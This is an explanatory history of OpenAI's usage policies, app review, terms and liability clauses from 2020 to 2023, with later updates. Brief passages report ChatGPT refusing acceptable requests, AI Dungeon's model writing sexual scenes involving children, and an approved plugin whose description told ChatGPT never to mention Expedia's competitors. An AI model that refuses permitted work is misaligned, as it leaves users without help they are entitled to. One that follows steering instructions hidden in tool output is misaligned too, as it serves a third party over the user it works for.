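# OpenAI's usage policies from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, 2020–2023

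## From reviewing every application to open access, 2020–2022

OpenAI's usage policies are the company's rules on what people may and may not do with its AI models. They began in 2020 as conditions for software developers who wanted to build products on GPT-3, a language model that continues the text it is given. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which let a developer's software send text to the model and receive text back. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let the public use a later model of the same family without going through an outside developer's product.

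OpenAI's usage rules apply to people, so someone who produces spam through the API breaks them even if the model complies, and OpenAI can close the account. Separately, OpenAI can train a model to refuse certain requests. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) gives an example from guidelines that OpenAI had just published for ChatGPT, under which the chatbot should decline a request for pornography. The original GPT-3 had no comparable training, so in 2020 OpenAI relied mainly on controlling who could use the model and for what.

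### Why OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API

When OpenAI (2020) announced the API on 11 June 2020, it gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model as open source. Sales would help pay for research, and smaller businesses could use models that were too large and expensive for them to run. Because of the risk of misuse, OpenAI also wanted to be able to widen or withdraw access as it learned what people did with the API, which it could not do after an open-source release. It had already faced this problem with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which it feared people would use for disinformation.

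The announcement listed four "obviously harmful" uses that OpenAI would cut off: harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that the company at first admitted only customers it considered qualified. By 18 September 2020, when OpenAI updated the questions and answers attached to the announcement, it had added intentional deception to the list and widened the general test to any use that caused, or was intended to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm. It would also end access for applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their end users, so a developer who meant no harm could still lose access.

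The same update described a mandatory "production review" that every application had to pass before it went live. OpenAI's reviewers asked five questions:

- Did OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
- How open-ended was the application?
- How risky was it?
- How did the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who were the end users?

OpenAI worried most about open-ended products, which let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject from any prompt, because they gave strangers nearly all of GPT-3's capabilities. OpenAI considered a product safer if its developer kept a person in the loop, restricted who could use it, filtered its outputs, limited the length of inputs and outputs, monitored traffic or confined the product to one topic.

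By March 2021, more than 300 applications were live and producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI still reviewed every application. It required measures such as rate limits or user testing before launch, watched for misuse afterwards, and probed applications for weaknesses. It also offered a content filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The filter was set to err on the side of caution, which led to more false alarms.

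### What a developer had to submit

For the pre-launch review, developers filled in an online form. In the version that OpenAI later retired, they first gave their name, the email address of their API account, a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website. People without a company could write "Personal Usage". Developers then confirmed that they had read the use-case guidelines, described their application in no more than five lines, ticked the API features it used and chose the category closest to its main purpose. OpenAI listed its prices to help developers estimate their usage. A million tokens (fragments of text, about four characters long in English) cost roughly $60 on davinci, the most capable GPT-3 model, and $6 on the smaller curie.

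The developer next had to submit a demonstration video of at most two minutes per feature. The video had to show the application running on several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate, so that the reviewer could see how it responded to uses outside its purpose.

In the next section, on security and risk, developers gave the maximum length of text an end user could enter, excluding anything the application added behind the scenes, and the maximum length of the output. Anyone who wanted more than the default limits had to explain why. OpenAI also asked who the end users were, the terms of any free trial, and which safeguards were in place. Its examples of safeguards included rate limits, filters, the handling of personal data, and notices that a machine had written the text.

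OpenAI said it would typically reply within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, "in some cases", a rejection. In the developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, an OpenAI staff member wrote that the review was mainly for product safety and that a high-level summary of the system would be enough. A rejection did not have to be final, and the staff member said the team tried to give rejected developers enough feedback to amend their product.

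Much of this review relied on what developers reported about themselves. Before the public had used the product, the reviewer saw a video recorded by the developer and the limits the developer had written down. That was enough to catch a bad idea or a missing safeguard, but OpenAI could find out how thousands of strangers would use the product only by monitoring them.

### From "almost always" to "disallowed"

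OpenAI published use-case guidelines that sorted applications into grades, to tell developers in advance what would pass. In the developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) advised reading the guidelines before investing much time in a product, but warned that OpenAI judged every application case by case. The handbook's sample program, which answered questions only from a file of supplied answers, fell into the top grade, "Almost-always approvable", but Tingiris did not treat the grade as a guarantee.

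Uses in the middle grade, which OpenAI "sometimes" approved, had to meet conditions. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted the rule for summarization tools, which required that the input be no longer than a paragraph, or 150 tokens, and that the developer use the content filter to exclude unsafe text. For article-writing tools, the guidelines at one point limited the user's own input to about 50 tokens and generally ruled out products that generated a paragraph or more, unless the text had a fixed form such as a recipe or a cover letter.

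The disallowed uses included any application that misled end users into believing a human had written the responses, according to OpenAI's reply to Harish in the forum thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* That rule remained after OpenAI stopped reviewing applications. The January 2024 version of its *Usage policies* still required automated systems to disclose that people were dealing with AI, unless the context made it obvious.

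The guidelines changed quickly. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the company clarified on 26 February 2021 that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts, then added detailed case-by-case requirements two weeks later and material on code generation on 4 August.

The speed of change was a problem for developers. In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer complained that the rules had changed halfway through development and that their product was no longer allowed. Someone replied that chatbots needed a clear business or user purpose because of the risks listed in OpenAI's documentation, including false medical information, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence. The first developer countered that a game character could hardly misinform anyone, and that the ban on "non-platonic" responses looked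 like protection for OpenAI's image. Another participant had run a test chatbot without filters and found that it repeatedly described racist words as not racist. Both sides had a point, since the risk was real but the general rule for chatbots took no account of where a particular one would appear.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon was an open-ended text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude. A player typed any action or line of dialogue, and the model wrote what happened next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 on OpenAI's earlier, openly released technology and added GPT-3 in July 2020. In Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (7 May 2021), Simonite reported that OpenAI had required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but had not required Latitude to use them.

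In April 2021, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children, OpenAI told Wired. The company asked Latitude to act at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement that some content moderation decisions were hard but that this one was not. Latitude began testing its own filter on 26 April, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. By early May, OpenAI was requiring Latitude to use OpenAI's filtering technology, a spokesperson told Wired.

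Players revolted, mostly over errors and privacy. Some told Wired that a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that one player's character, a mother, could no longer hug her children goodbye, while other players posted scenes that the filter should have caught but missed. Latitude had not announced the test beforehand, and it then told players that if the system correctly flagged a story, staff might also read that player's other stories. Privacy mattered a great deal because many people used the game for erotica. One player who exploited a security flaw to download adventures found sexually explicit words in 31 percent of a sample of 188,000. Two players told Vice that they used the game therapeutically, one to work through childhood sexual abuse.

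Latitude later gave a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, saying that it had learned of the problem in early 2021 and had itself started the conversation with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy. Latitude said it had to either build filters very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked adult themes and fantasy violence, and that "the risk of getting shut down was real". The company apologised for an automatic system that had wrongly banned players, some of them for text that the model had produced unprompted. It also said that staff had to read players' stories to comply with OpenAI's requirements, a practice it ended in August 2021.

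It remains unclear whether OpenAI or Latitude raised the issue first, since each company credited itself. OpenAI's changelog has no entry between 12 March and 4 August 2021, so if the policy changed that spring, the company did not record it there. In both accounts, Latitude was under pressure because its only supplier of language models had set conditions.

A compromise followed in mid-August. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reported that requests caught by OpenAI's filter no longer stopped the game but went to Latitude's own, slower models. OpenAI thus kept the forbidden material off its system without controlling everything players could write. The episode also showed the limits of approving applications in advance, because the abuse was discovered through monitoring, about nine months after GPT-3 was added to the game.

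### Project December

The second dispute concerned a much smaller product. In 2020 Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, built a friendly chatbot called Samantha on GPT-3 and put it on a website, Project December, where visitors could also design their own chatbots. One visitor made a likeness of his dead fiancée. Fagone told the man's story in the San Francisco Chronicle in July 2021 (annotated version titled *The Simulation of Jessica*), and the site suddenly drew many more visitors.

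Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that days after the article ran, OpenAI raised the concern that people could train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. Rohrer had to water the project down to prevent possible misuse and add an automated monitoring tool, or shut it down. He refused, and OpenAI began to cut him off. He kept Samantha going for a while on weaker models and then ended it. On 1 September he posted an email from OpenAI that he called the chatbot's "death sentence". Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that ten days later he urged other developers to stop using GPT-3 and alleged that OpenAI was searching prompts for the name Samantha and closing any account that matched.

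He objected to the rules in principle. He argued that adults could choose to talk to a machine for their own purposes, and that the fear that a chatbot might tell people to kill themselves or how to vote was "a hyper-moral stance". He thought monitoring was especially out of place in what he called the most private conversation possible, one with no other person in it.

The Next Web's *I can't believe I have to say this* (2021) defended OpenAI by arguing that products like this one encouraged the public to think a text generator was sentient or could speak for the dead, which was not among OpenAI's reported concerns. OpenAI did not answer press questions at the time, so the public record of its conditions comes largely from Rohrer, who rejected them. The conditions do fit the standards OpenAI had published a year earlier, which treated a product that let visitors build any chatbot they liked,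 without monitoring, as the kind most open to misuse. Rohrer's argument from consent did little to address those standards, because OpenAI was also weighing harm to people outside the conversation. His privacy objection was stronger, and AI Dungeon's players had made the same complaint months before.

### How the review ended

OpenAI phased out the review over the following year. On 18 November 2021, it removed the API waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). It credited progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and the free content filter. It still reviewed applications before they went live, and it published a list of prohibited kinds of content at the same time as it removed the waitlist.

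Four months later, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (3 March 2022), OpenAI looked back on two years of this work and admitted that its rules and detection systems had at first focused on the wrong risks. The company had prepared for political disinformation and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malicious software. It had since stopped "hundreds of actors" who wanted to use GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

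Caps on the length of generated text had been one of the main instruments of the review. OpenAI introduced them because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand, and this was partly why developers had been filling in output limits on the review form. After a pilot study of long-form generation, OpenAI concluded that the caps had little effect on policy violations and that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. It also conceded that it had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

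OpenAI's post is good evidence of what the company decided and the reasons it gave, and its admissions carry some weight because they reflect badly on the company. The post is much weaker evidence of whether the system worked. The "hundreds of actors" are only those OpenAI caught, and the post doesn't include an estimate of how many others there were, the size of the pilot study, or the study's violation rates. OpenAI wrote that it was still "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on safety incidents. Without such figures, outsiders could not tell whether misuse was rare or just hard to detect.

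The remaining steps all came in 2022, according to the changelog. On 9 March OpenAI reworked the process into "App Review", which used a simpler form. In June it reorganised the guidelines by category of application, each with its own requirements. The decisive change came on 25 October, when developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. Using a form titled "App Registration", they sent a short description and a video and confirmed their compliance. They could then launch immediately if the application passed along an identifier for each end user. The instructions for the video no longer mentioned an inappropriate input.

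Developers had mixed reactions in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*. Several welcomed the end of long delays, which suggests that OpenAI had not always met its promised two-day turnaround. One worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Developers now bore that risk because OpenAI no longer settled such doubts before launch.

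OpenAI dropped registration two weeks later, on 9 November 2022, and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. In the fuller notice, which a developer quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI predicted that this would prevent misuse more effectively and spare developers "up-front friction". When ChatGPT opened three weeks later, OpenAI no longer had to review a new GPT-3 product before the public used it, and developers had taken on the duties that replaced review.

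The change drew wider notice only in March 2023, when TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported it as part of a new policy for developers. A spokesperson explained the change by saying that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority" of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. The high approval rate could mean that the reviews added little, but effective reviews could have produced the same rate. OpenAI's staff had described helping developers fix products that they first turned down, and the published guidelines must have discouraged some people from applying. TechCrunch also pointed to a commercial motive, since automated checks allowed OpenAI to take on more developers while it was under pressure to turn a profit.

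Some outside observers thought the safeguards that replaced application review were inadequate. In February 2024 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called for a standardized safety framework for products that third parties build on AI companies' APIs. It judged the existing safety tools less sophisticated than those of other major web platforms. OpenAI has since brought back advance checks in some areas. Developers who want to offer an app inside ChatGPT must submit it to the company (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*), and the policies in force since 20 November 2026 include approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses (OpenAI, *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026).

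## What the rules prohibited, and how the wording changed

Once OpenAI stopped approving applications, developers had to work out from the written policies whether they could launch a product. From November 2021 to February 2023, those policies consisted of use-case rules, which covered what a product was for, and content rules, which covered the text the model wrote. OpenAI then merged them into one set of rules for all users, which it soon expanded.

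### The nine content categories of November 2021

When OpenAI removed the API waitlist, it prohibited users from "knowingly generating—or allowing others to knowingly generate" nine kinds of content:

- **Hate:** expressing or encouraging hatred of people because of their identity.
- **Harassment:** text intended to threaten or bully an individual.
- **Violence:** glorifying violence, or celebrating suffering or humiliation.
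- **Self-harm:** encouraging or depicting acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders.
- **Adult:** text meant to arouse sexual excitement or promote sexual services, except sex education and wellness.
- **Political:** attempts to influence the political process, and campaign material.
- **Spam:** unsolicited bulk content.
- **Deception:** false or misleading text, such as fraud and disinformation.
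- **Malware:** ransomware, viruses and other harmful software.

Some definitions were broader than others. A novelist could describe a fight without glorifying violence, but the ban on self-harm content covered any depiction, including a scene in a novel. The word "knowingly" mattered most for deception, since language models often produce false statements that nobody intended.

OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable use, so the ban covered some material that the company considered acceptable. Seven months earlier, a filter had badly misjudged AI Dungeon players' stories. OpenAI was testing filters for particular categories with some customers and said it intended to allow more content as they improved. In February 2023, however, it widened the ban to include adult industries and dating apps. By October 2025, OpenAI's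 policies no longer contained the general ban but prohibited sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and the sexualization of minors.

### From two policies to one list

*Get Started* (솔웅, 2023), by a Korean software developer, reproduces the policies of 9 November 2022, the day OpenAI dropped registration. The use-case policy prohibited products aimed at illegal or harmful industries, misusing personal data, promoting dishonesty, deceiving or manipulating users, or influencing politics. Earlier guidelines had ruled out whole formats, such as tweet generators, whereas the new ones listed harmful purposes, in keeping with the "outcomes-based approach" that OpenAI had recorded in its changelog two weeks before.

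The content policy kept the nine categories, with "Adult" renamed "Sexual", but OpenAI had removed "knowingly" from the sentence that introduced them. The policy now did not allow developers or their end users to generate such content.

On 15 February 2023, OpenAI combined the two policies into a list of 14 disallowed uses. The list applied to all users of its models, tools and services, including people who used ChatGPT directly. The table compares the main categories. Its first column covers only the content list, not the separate use-case guidelines that were also in force in 2021.

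| Subject | Content list, November 2021 | Both policies, November 2022 | Single list, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | Three categories | Three categories | One heading for all three |
| Self-harm | Own category | Own category | Not named; closest heading is high risk of physical harm |
| Sexual content | Adult content | Sexual content | Adult content, adult industries and dating apps |
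| Harm to children | No separate category | No separate category | Child sexual abuse material and anything that exploits or harms children |
| Politics | Influencing politics; campaign material | Political content; products that try to influence politics | Political campaigning or lobbying |
| Spam and deception | Two categories | Two categories, plus products that promote dishonesty or deceive users | Fraudulent or deceptive activity |
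| Malware | Own category | Own category | Own heading |
| Personal data | No category | Products that misuse it | Activity that violates people's privacy |
| Other illegal or dangerous activity | No category | Illegal or harmful industries | Illegal activity; high risk of physical or economic harm |
| Law, finance, health, government | No category | Allowed, with two duties | Certain activities prohibited |

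Most of the new headings described activities instead of text, so a dating app broke the February rules even if every message it produced was harmless. The new list covered more but gave developers less guidance, because OpenAI had dropped the definitions. It did not explain, for example, what "high risk of economic harm" meant, so the maker of a lending app could not tell from the list whether the product was allowed.

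The subjects OpenAI prohibited were common across the industry. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 AI developers, found that 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, both of which OpenAI had covered since 2021. Privacy and harm to children each appeared in 21 policies. The study also noted that content bans generally apply to generating the material, so a person may still ask a model to judge whether a text is hateful.

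### The March 2023 expansion

OpenAI soon replaced the short list with a longer text that put examples under the headings and added rules for plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services to get data or take actions. The changelog in OpenAI's current policies does not mention this revision and has no entries between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024.

OpenAI most likely added the rules for plugins on 23 March 2023, the day it announced ChatGPT plugins, since they would have had little purpose earlier. Press coverage is a poor guide to the date, because TechCrunch reported the end of application review as new that month, when it was already months old. The changelog has no entry for the plugin rules, which also makes it weaker evidence for other periods, including the AI Dungeon dispute in the spring of 2021.

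*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercriminals' use of uncensored language models, includes part of the longer list in its instructions for scoring harmful outputs. Under physical harm, OpenAI now listed weapons development, military uses, the operation of energy, transport and water systems, and self-harm content. Under adult content, it listed erotic chat and pornography. It defined malware as code designed to disrupt, damage or break into a computer system.

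OpenAI had published the March definitions of self-harm and sexual content in November 2021, but had left them out of the February list. Other March examples may only have spelled out what a February heading already covered. For instance, using a model to run a water plant could have counted as an activity with a high risk of physical harm under the February list. The March text was clearly more specific than the February one, but it is harder to say how much more it prohibited.

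One of the new plugin rules prohibited irrelevant, unnecessary or deceptive instructions in the descriptions and responses that a plugin sent to ChatGPT, including instructions that "attempt to steer or set model behavior". In the developer forum thread *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*, several developers objected that plugins often had to include instructions on how to present their results. One developer said that without such an instruction, ChatGPT's responses often didn't mention that the data displayed was not quite what the user had asked for.

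The same developer had found that the travel company Expedia's plugin, which OpenAI had approved, included an instruction that ChatGPT never mention companies other than Expedia and its sub-brands when passing on results. Chase W. Norton, a developer who defended the rule, argued that plugins should supply data and leave ChatGPT to decide how to use it. His argument matched OpenAI's published advice to return raw data where possible, but it did not explain why OpenAI had approved Expedia's plugin. Either OpenAI interpreted its rule more narrowly than these developers did, or it had not applied the rule to Expedia.

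Developers could also struggle to tell which rule a decision was based on. In the forum post *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, Dariel asked other members why OpenAI had rejected a plugin. One member who replied could only guess, and first suggested the rule on disclaimers.

### High-risk fields, disclosure and simulated people

OpenAI changed its rules for sensitive professions more than any others. In the November 2022 policies that 솔웅 copied, it listed criminal justice, law enforcement, legal services, government, healthcare, therapy, wellness, coaching, finance and news as fields with a greater risk of harm. Developers could build products for all of these fields if they tested the model thoroughly for accuracy, were open with users about its limitations, and had a team with expertise in the field that followed the relevant laws.

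In February 2023, OpenAI replaced these general conditions with bans on particular activities, which were not equally strict:

- **Law:** no unauthorized practice of law, and no tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed the information.
- **Finance:** no tailored financial advice without the same kind of review.
- **Health:** no telling people that they have or do not have a condition, and no instructions for treating or curing one.
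- **Government:** no "high risk government decision-making".

The health rule had no exception for review by a qualified person, so, read literally, it prohibited a diagnosis tool even if a doctor checked its answers. The government rule had no exception either, and the February list did not specify which decisions were high risk. The list no longer named therapy, wellness or coaching, and a wellness app that avoided diagnosis and treatment now faced fewer written conditions than in November.

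Consumer products in medicine, finance, law and news also had to carry a disclaimer that they used AI and that AI had limitations. OpenAI required the disclaimer "where else warranted" too, which left developers to judge when it was needed. A disclaimer did not replace professional review, so a company that gave unreviewed, tailored financial advice broke the rules even if it clearly warned its customers.

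Another rule required automated systems, including chatbots, to tell users that they were dealing with AI. The older rule had only banned misleading people about who had written a response, so a developer could arguably comply by making no false claim. The policies in force since 20 November 2026 prohibit deceit and impersonation but do not include a general duty to disclose AI use.

OpenAI required products that simulated another person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". Chatbots depicting historical public figures were exempt. Under this rule, a chatbot that a Project December user made of a dead fiancée would have needed a label, since she was not a historical public figure and could no longer consent, but it would not have needed anyone's permission. The rule protected users from being fooled more than it protected the person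 being imitated. The November 2026 policies put more weight on consent, but only where the use of someone's likeness "could confuse authenticity".

### The guidelines for ChatGPT's answers

On 16 February 2023, a day after the merger, OpenAI published a separate set of rules, easily confused with the usage policies. *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* contained instructions used in fine-tuning, the stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Kopytoff reported that the document dated from July 2022 and that OpenAI had updated it that December in light of ChatGPT's launch.

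OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explained that human reviewers used the guidelines to rate possible answers to a range of example inputs, and that the model generalized from those ratings to requests no reviewer had seen. The guidelines ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI met the reviewers weekly to settle questions. It published only the portion of the guidelines on political and controversial subjects.

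According to Kopytoff, ChatGPT's guidelines required it to decline requests for content that promoted hate or glorified violence, and their wording was nearly the same as that of the November 2021 list. The guidelines also covered permitted questions. ChatGPT could give an argument for using more fossil fuels. If a user asked for an argument in favour of genocide, it was supposed to describe what historical people and movements had argued, without making the case in its own voice.

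When ChatGPT did not follow these guidelines, its training had failed, but the user had not necessarily broken a rule. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes refused acceptable requests and answered others it should have refused. ChatGPT's responses were therefore poor evidence of which uses OpenAI allowed.

### A legal chatbot under successive versions

Suppose a company wants to offer tenants a chatbot. A tenant describes a broken boiler and the terms of the lease, and the chatbot advises them whether to withhold rent.

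In 2021 the company would have had to submit the chatbot for review before launch. Packt's developer handbook, published that August, quoted OpenAI's definition of safety, which included freedom from social harm and misinformation. Wrong legal advice could plausibly count as either. An undated answer in the forum thread *Is it allowed if I use the API* ruled out open-ended chatbots partly because they might stray into "high-stakes domains such as medical or legal advice". A chatbot confined to tenancy law was not open-ended, and none of the nine content categories mentioned legal advice, so the outcome would have depended on the reviewer. By November 2022 the company could have launched without asking OpenAI first, provided it tested the chatbot, explained its limitations and had legal expertise on the team.

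The February 2023 rules prohibited a chatbot from giving tailored legal advice on tenancy unless a qualified person reviewed the information, which would remove much of the appeal of an instant chatbot. A company could still offer general information about tenancy law if it included a disclaimer and told users they were talking to an AI. The March 2023 version kept the ban on unreviewed, tailored legal advice word for word.

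It was less clear whether the ban also covered a tenant who asked ChatGPT the same question. "Offering" advice suggests a service to someone else, but the policies applied to all users. In May 2023 a volunteer fact-checker on Twitter quoted the rule in a note and warned that the use described in a tweet might violate it. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves the note.

OpenAI reorganized the rules twice before it resolved this ambiguity. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reported that in January 2024 OpenAI sorted the rules into three lists and barred from its GPT Store any custom chatbots that performed regulated activities. In October 2025, OpenAI returned to a single list, which prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Bloomberg Government's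 *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that the update mostly changed the wording and that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. Some lawyers had mistakenly celebrated the update as an outright ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. A comment in the forum discussion *ChatGPT’s usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice* also quoted a report in The Verge that the rule was "not a new change to our terms".

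The lawyers' mistake shows the limits of comparing policy texts. The wording records what OpenAI told people they could do, but not how its models behaved or whether anyone lost an account. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described warnings, suspensions and bans for users who repeatedly entered prohibited prompts. The legal-advice rule doesn't show how often OpenAI used those penalties to enforce it, or whether a change in wording altered what OpenAI's reviewers did.

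The November 2026 version finally distinguishes the company from the tenant. OpenAI now prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease does neither. The company still needs a lawyer, but OpenAI does not define "appropriate" involvement, and the lawyer might no longer have to check every answer, which the 2023 wording implied was necessary. The company also must not suggest that the chatbot is a qualified lawyer. In its summary of the update, OpenAI said it had clarified the requirements for high-stakes uses, which now cover actions and submissions as well as decisions. If the chatbot also filed the tenant's claim in court, a person would have to review the filing.

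## What developers and users were made responsible for

Developers who built products on OpenAI's models and people who used ChatGPT directly both accepted the usage policies as part of a contract. In its terms of use of 14 March 2023, OpenAI (2023) incorporated the usage policies, the sharing and publication policy and any other written guidelines, and treated anyone who used its services as having agreed to the terms. A customer who broke a usage policy therefore also broke the contract, and OpenAI could close the account without showing that the customer had broken a law.

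### Answering for end users and published text

Developers had been responsible for what their end users did since at least November 2021, when OpenAI banned "allowing others to knowingly generate" prohibited content. A developer who read a user's threats and did nothing had plainly allowed them, but one who never read them could deny having allowed them. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) of 28 August closed most of that gap. Customers agreed that they "will not permit End Users to" break the law or OpenAI's policies, and accepted responsibility for everything that happened under their account, including what people did through their application. If a tenant used the tenancy chatbot to write threats to a landlord, the company was responsible to OpenAI even if no employee had seen the messages.

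OpenAI wanted a named person or company to take responsibility for published text. An early version of its *Sharing & Publication Policy* let people post output on social media if they reviewed each piece by hand, put their own or their company's name to it, and labelled it clearly as AI-generated. Authors could publish a book written partly with the API if they explained, for example in a foreword, how they had divided the drafting and editing with the model. They could not present the text as wholly human or wholly machine-written, and "it is a human who must take ultimate responsibility" for it. OpenAI supplied a statement for authors to copy, in which they confirmed that they had reviewed, edited and revised the draft.

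In the early version, OpenAI also warned that users were dealing with "the raw model", whose biased or negative responses it did not filter out, so the person posting the text was often the only check on it. Developers of social media applications still had to pass App Review. OpenAI dropped that requirement from a later version of its *Sharing & publication policy* but left authors' duties almost unchanged.

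### The terms of March 2023

The March 2023 terms extended this approach to all output, published or not. OpenAI gave users whatever rights it had in the text its models produced, provided they complied with the terms. Users became responsible for their input and the output, and had to ensure that neither broke the law or OpenAI's rules. They also had to evaluate the output's accuracy, including by having a person review it, but OpenAI left them to decide how much checking was "appropriate for your use case".

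The liability clauses were more one-sided. An indemnity clause required users to defend OpenAI against claims arising from their use of its services and to cover its losses and legal fees. OpenAI supplied the services "as is" and, where the law allowed, limited its own liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A free ChatGPT user could therefore recover at most $100 from OpenAI, but the terms did not cap what that user might owe the company.

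Under these terms, OpenAI also kept the right to act on a breach later if it did not act at once, so a developer could not treat months of silence as approval. The old pre-launch review had given developers an answer.

### Separate terms for businesses

The March terms covered both developers and ChatGPT users. By 28 August 2023, OpenAI had written separate terms for businesses and developers, while individuals who used ChatGPT or the image generator DALL·E remained under the terms of use. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) of 14 November kept that division but changed which claims each side paid for.

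| | Terms of use, March 2023 | Business terms, August 2023 | Business terms, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to them | All customers | Businesses and developers | Businesses and developers |
| Claims the customer covered | Any arising from its use of the services, its content, its products or a breach | Third-party claims over breaches, its applications, its input or the output | Third-party claims over breaches, its applications or its input |
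| Claims OpenAI covered | None | Claims that its services infringed intellectual property, except those arising from input or output | Claims that its services or training data infringed intellectual property, except those arising from input |
| Limit on liability | OpenAI's only: 12 months' fees or $100 | Both sides': 12 months' fees | Both sides': 12 months' fees, but with no limit on indemnities |

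The table leaves out some exceptions, such as those for gross negligence. In August, a business had to cover OpenAI's costs if someone sued over text the model had written. The main change in November was that OpenAI removed output from the customer's indemnity and stopped excluding it from its own. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) now expressly cover API customers against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property, although one exception depends on what the customer or its end users "knew or should have known".

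This protection covered only intellectual property, so it would not have helped the tenancy company if a tenant sued over bad advice. It also excluded claims arising from the customer's failure to follow the agreement, which included the usage policies. Both the August and November terms made customers "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output was accurate and suitable for their purpose.

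### The ban on building competing models

The March 2023 terms barred customers from using output to develop models that competed with OpenAI. This restriction protected OpenAI's business more directly than it protected the public, because a rival could otherwise train its own model to imitate a large collection of ChatGPT's answers. In the August and November business terms, OpenAI added two exceptions. Customers could train models that classified or organized data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models, and they could fine-tune models that OpenAI offered for fine-tuning.

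In November 2026, OpenAI added a detailed version of the rule to its usage policies. The rule bars customers from using OpenAI's models or their output to produce, select or supply training material for models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's. This includes writing training tasks, scoring another model's answers and filtering data. The ban also applies to people who do this work for others, even if they never train a model. Research, software development and benchmarking remain allowed within those limits, as do uses that a customer's agreement expressly permits.

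OpenAI described the change as a clarification of existing restrictions. This is partly right because scores and labels produced by a model are also output, and using them to train a competitor already looked like a breach in 2023. But the 2026 text is much more explicit about people who only supply the material, and it comes with a safety rationale that the 2023 contracts did not offer. OpenAI argues that training on its output can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This concern is reasonable, but commercial interest better explains why the rule also bans competitors with equally strong safeguards.

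### Tools for developers and penalties for misuse

OpenAI gave developers some help with their duties. By August 2022, it had followed its early content filter with the moderation endpoint, a free classifier for checking text. That October, it updated its advice on safety best practices.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explained how OpenAI built the classifier. The company trained it to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, partly using samples of its own traffic with personal information masked. The harassment category was not yet ready for developers to use.

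Prohibited text was hard to find because it was rare. Among sampled prompts, only 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats, or about 400 and 170 per million. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless prompts would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million. Earlier versions of the classifier also made biased errors, such as labeling the phrase "black women" hateful with high confidence. The team partly corrected this by adding artificial examples to the training data.

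The endpoint also covered much less than the usage policies. It had no categories for spam, fraud, malware, political campaigning or unreviewed legal advice, so a developer could check every message with it and still break the rules.

OpenAI also ran its own checks. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, automated classifiers looked for content that might violate the policies, while human reviewers made sure the classifiers were blocking the right material and studied how people used the models. The company investigated unusual API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. Repeat offenders received a warning, then a temporary suspension and, in severe cases, a ban.

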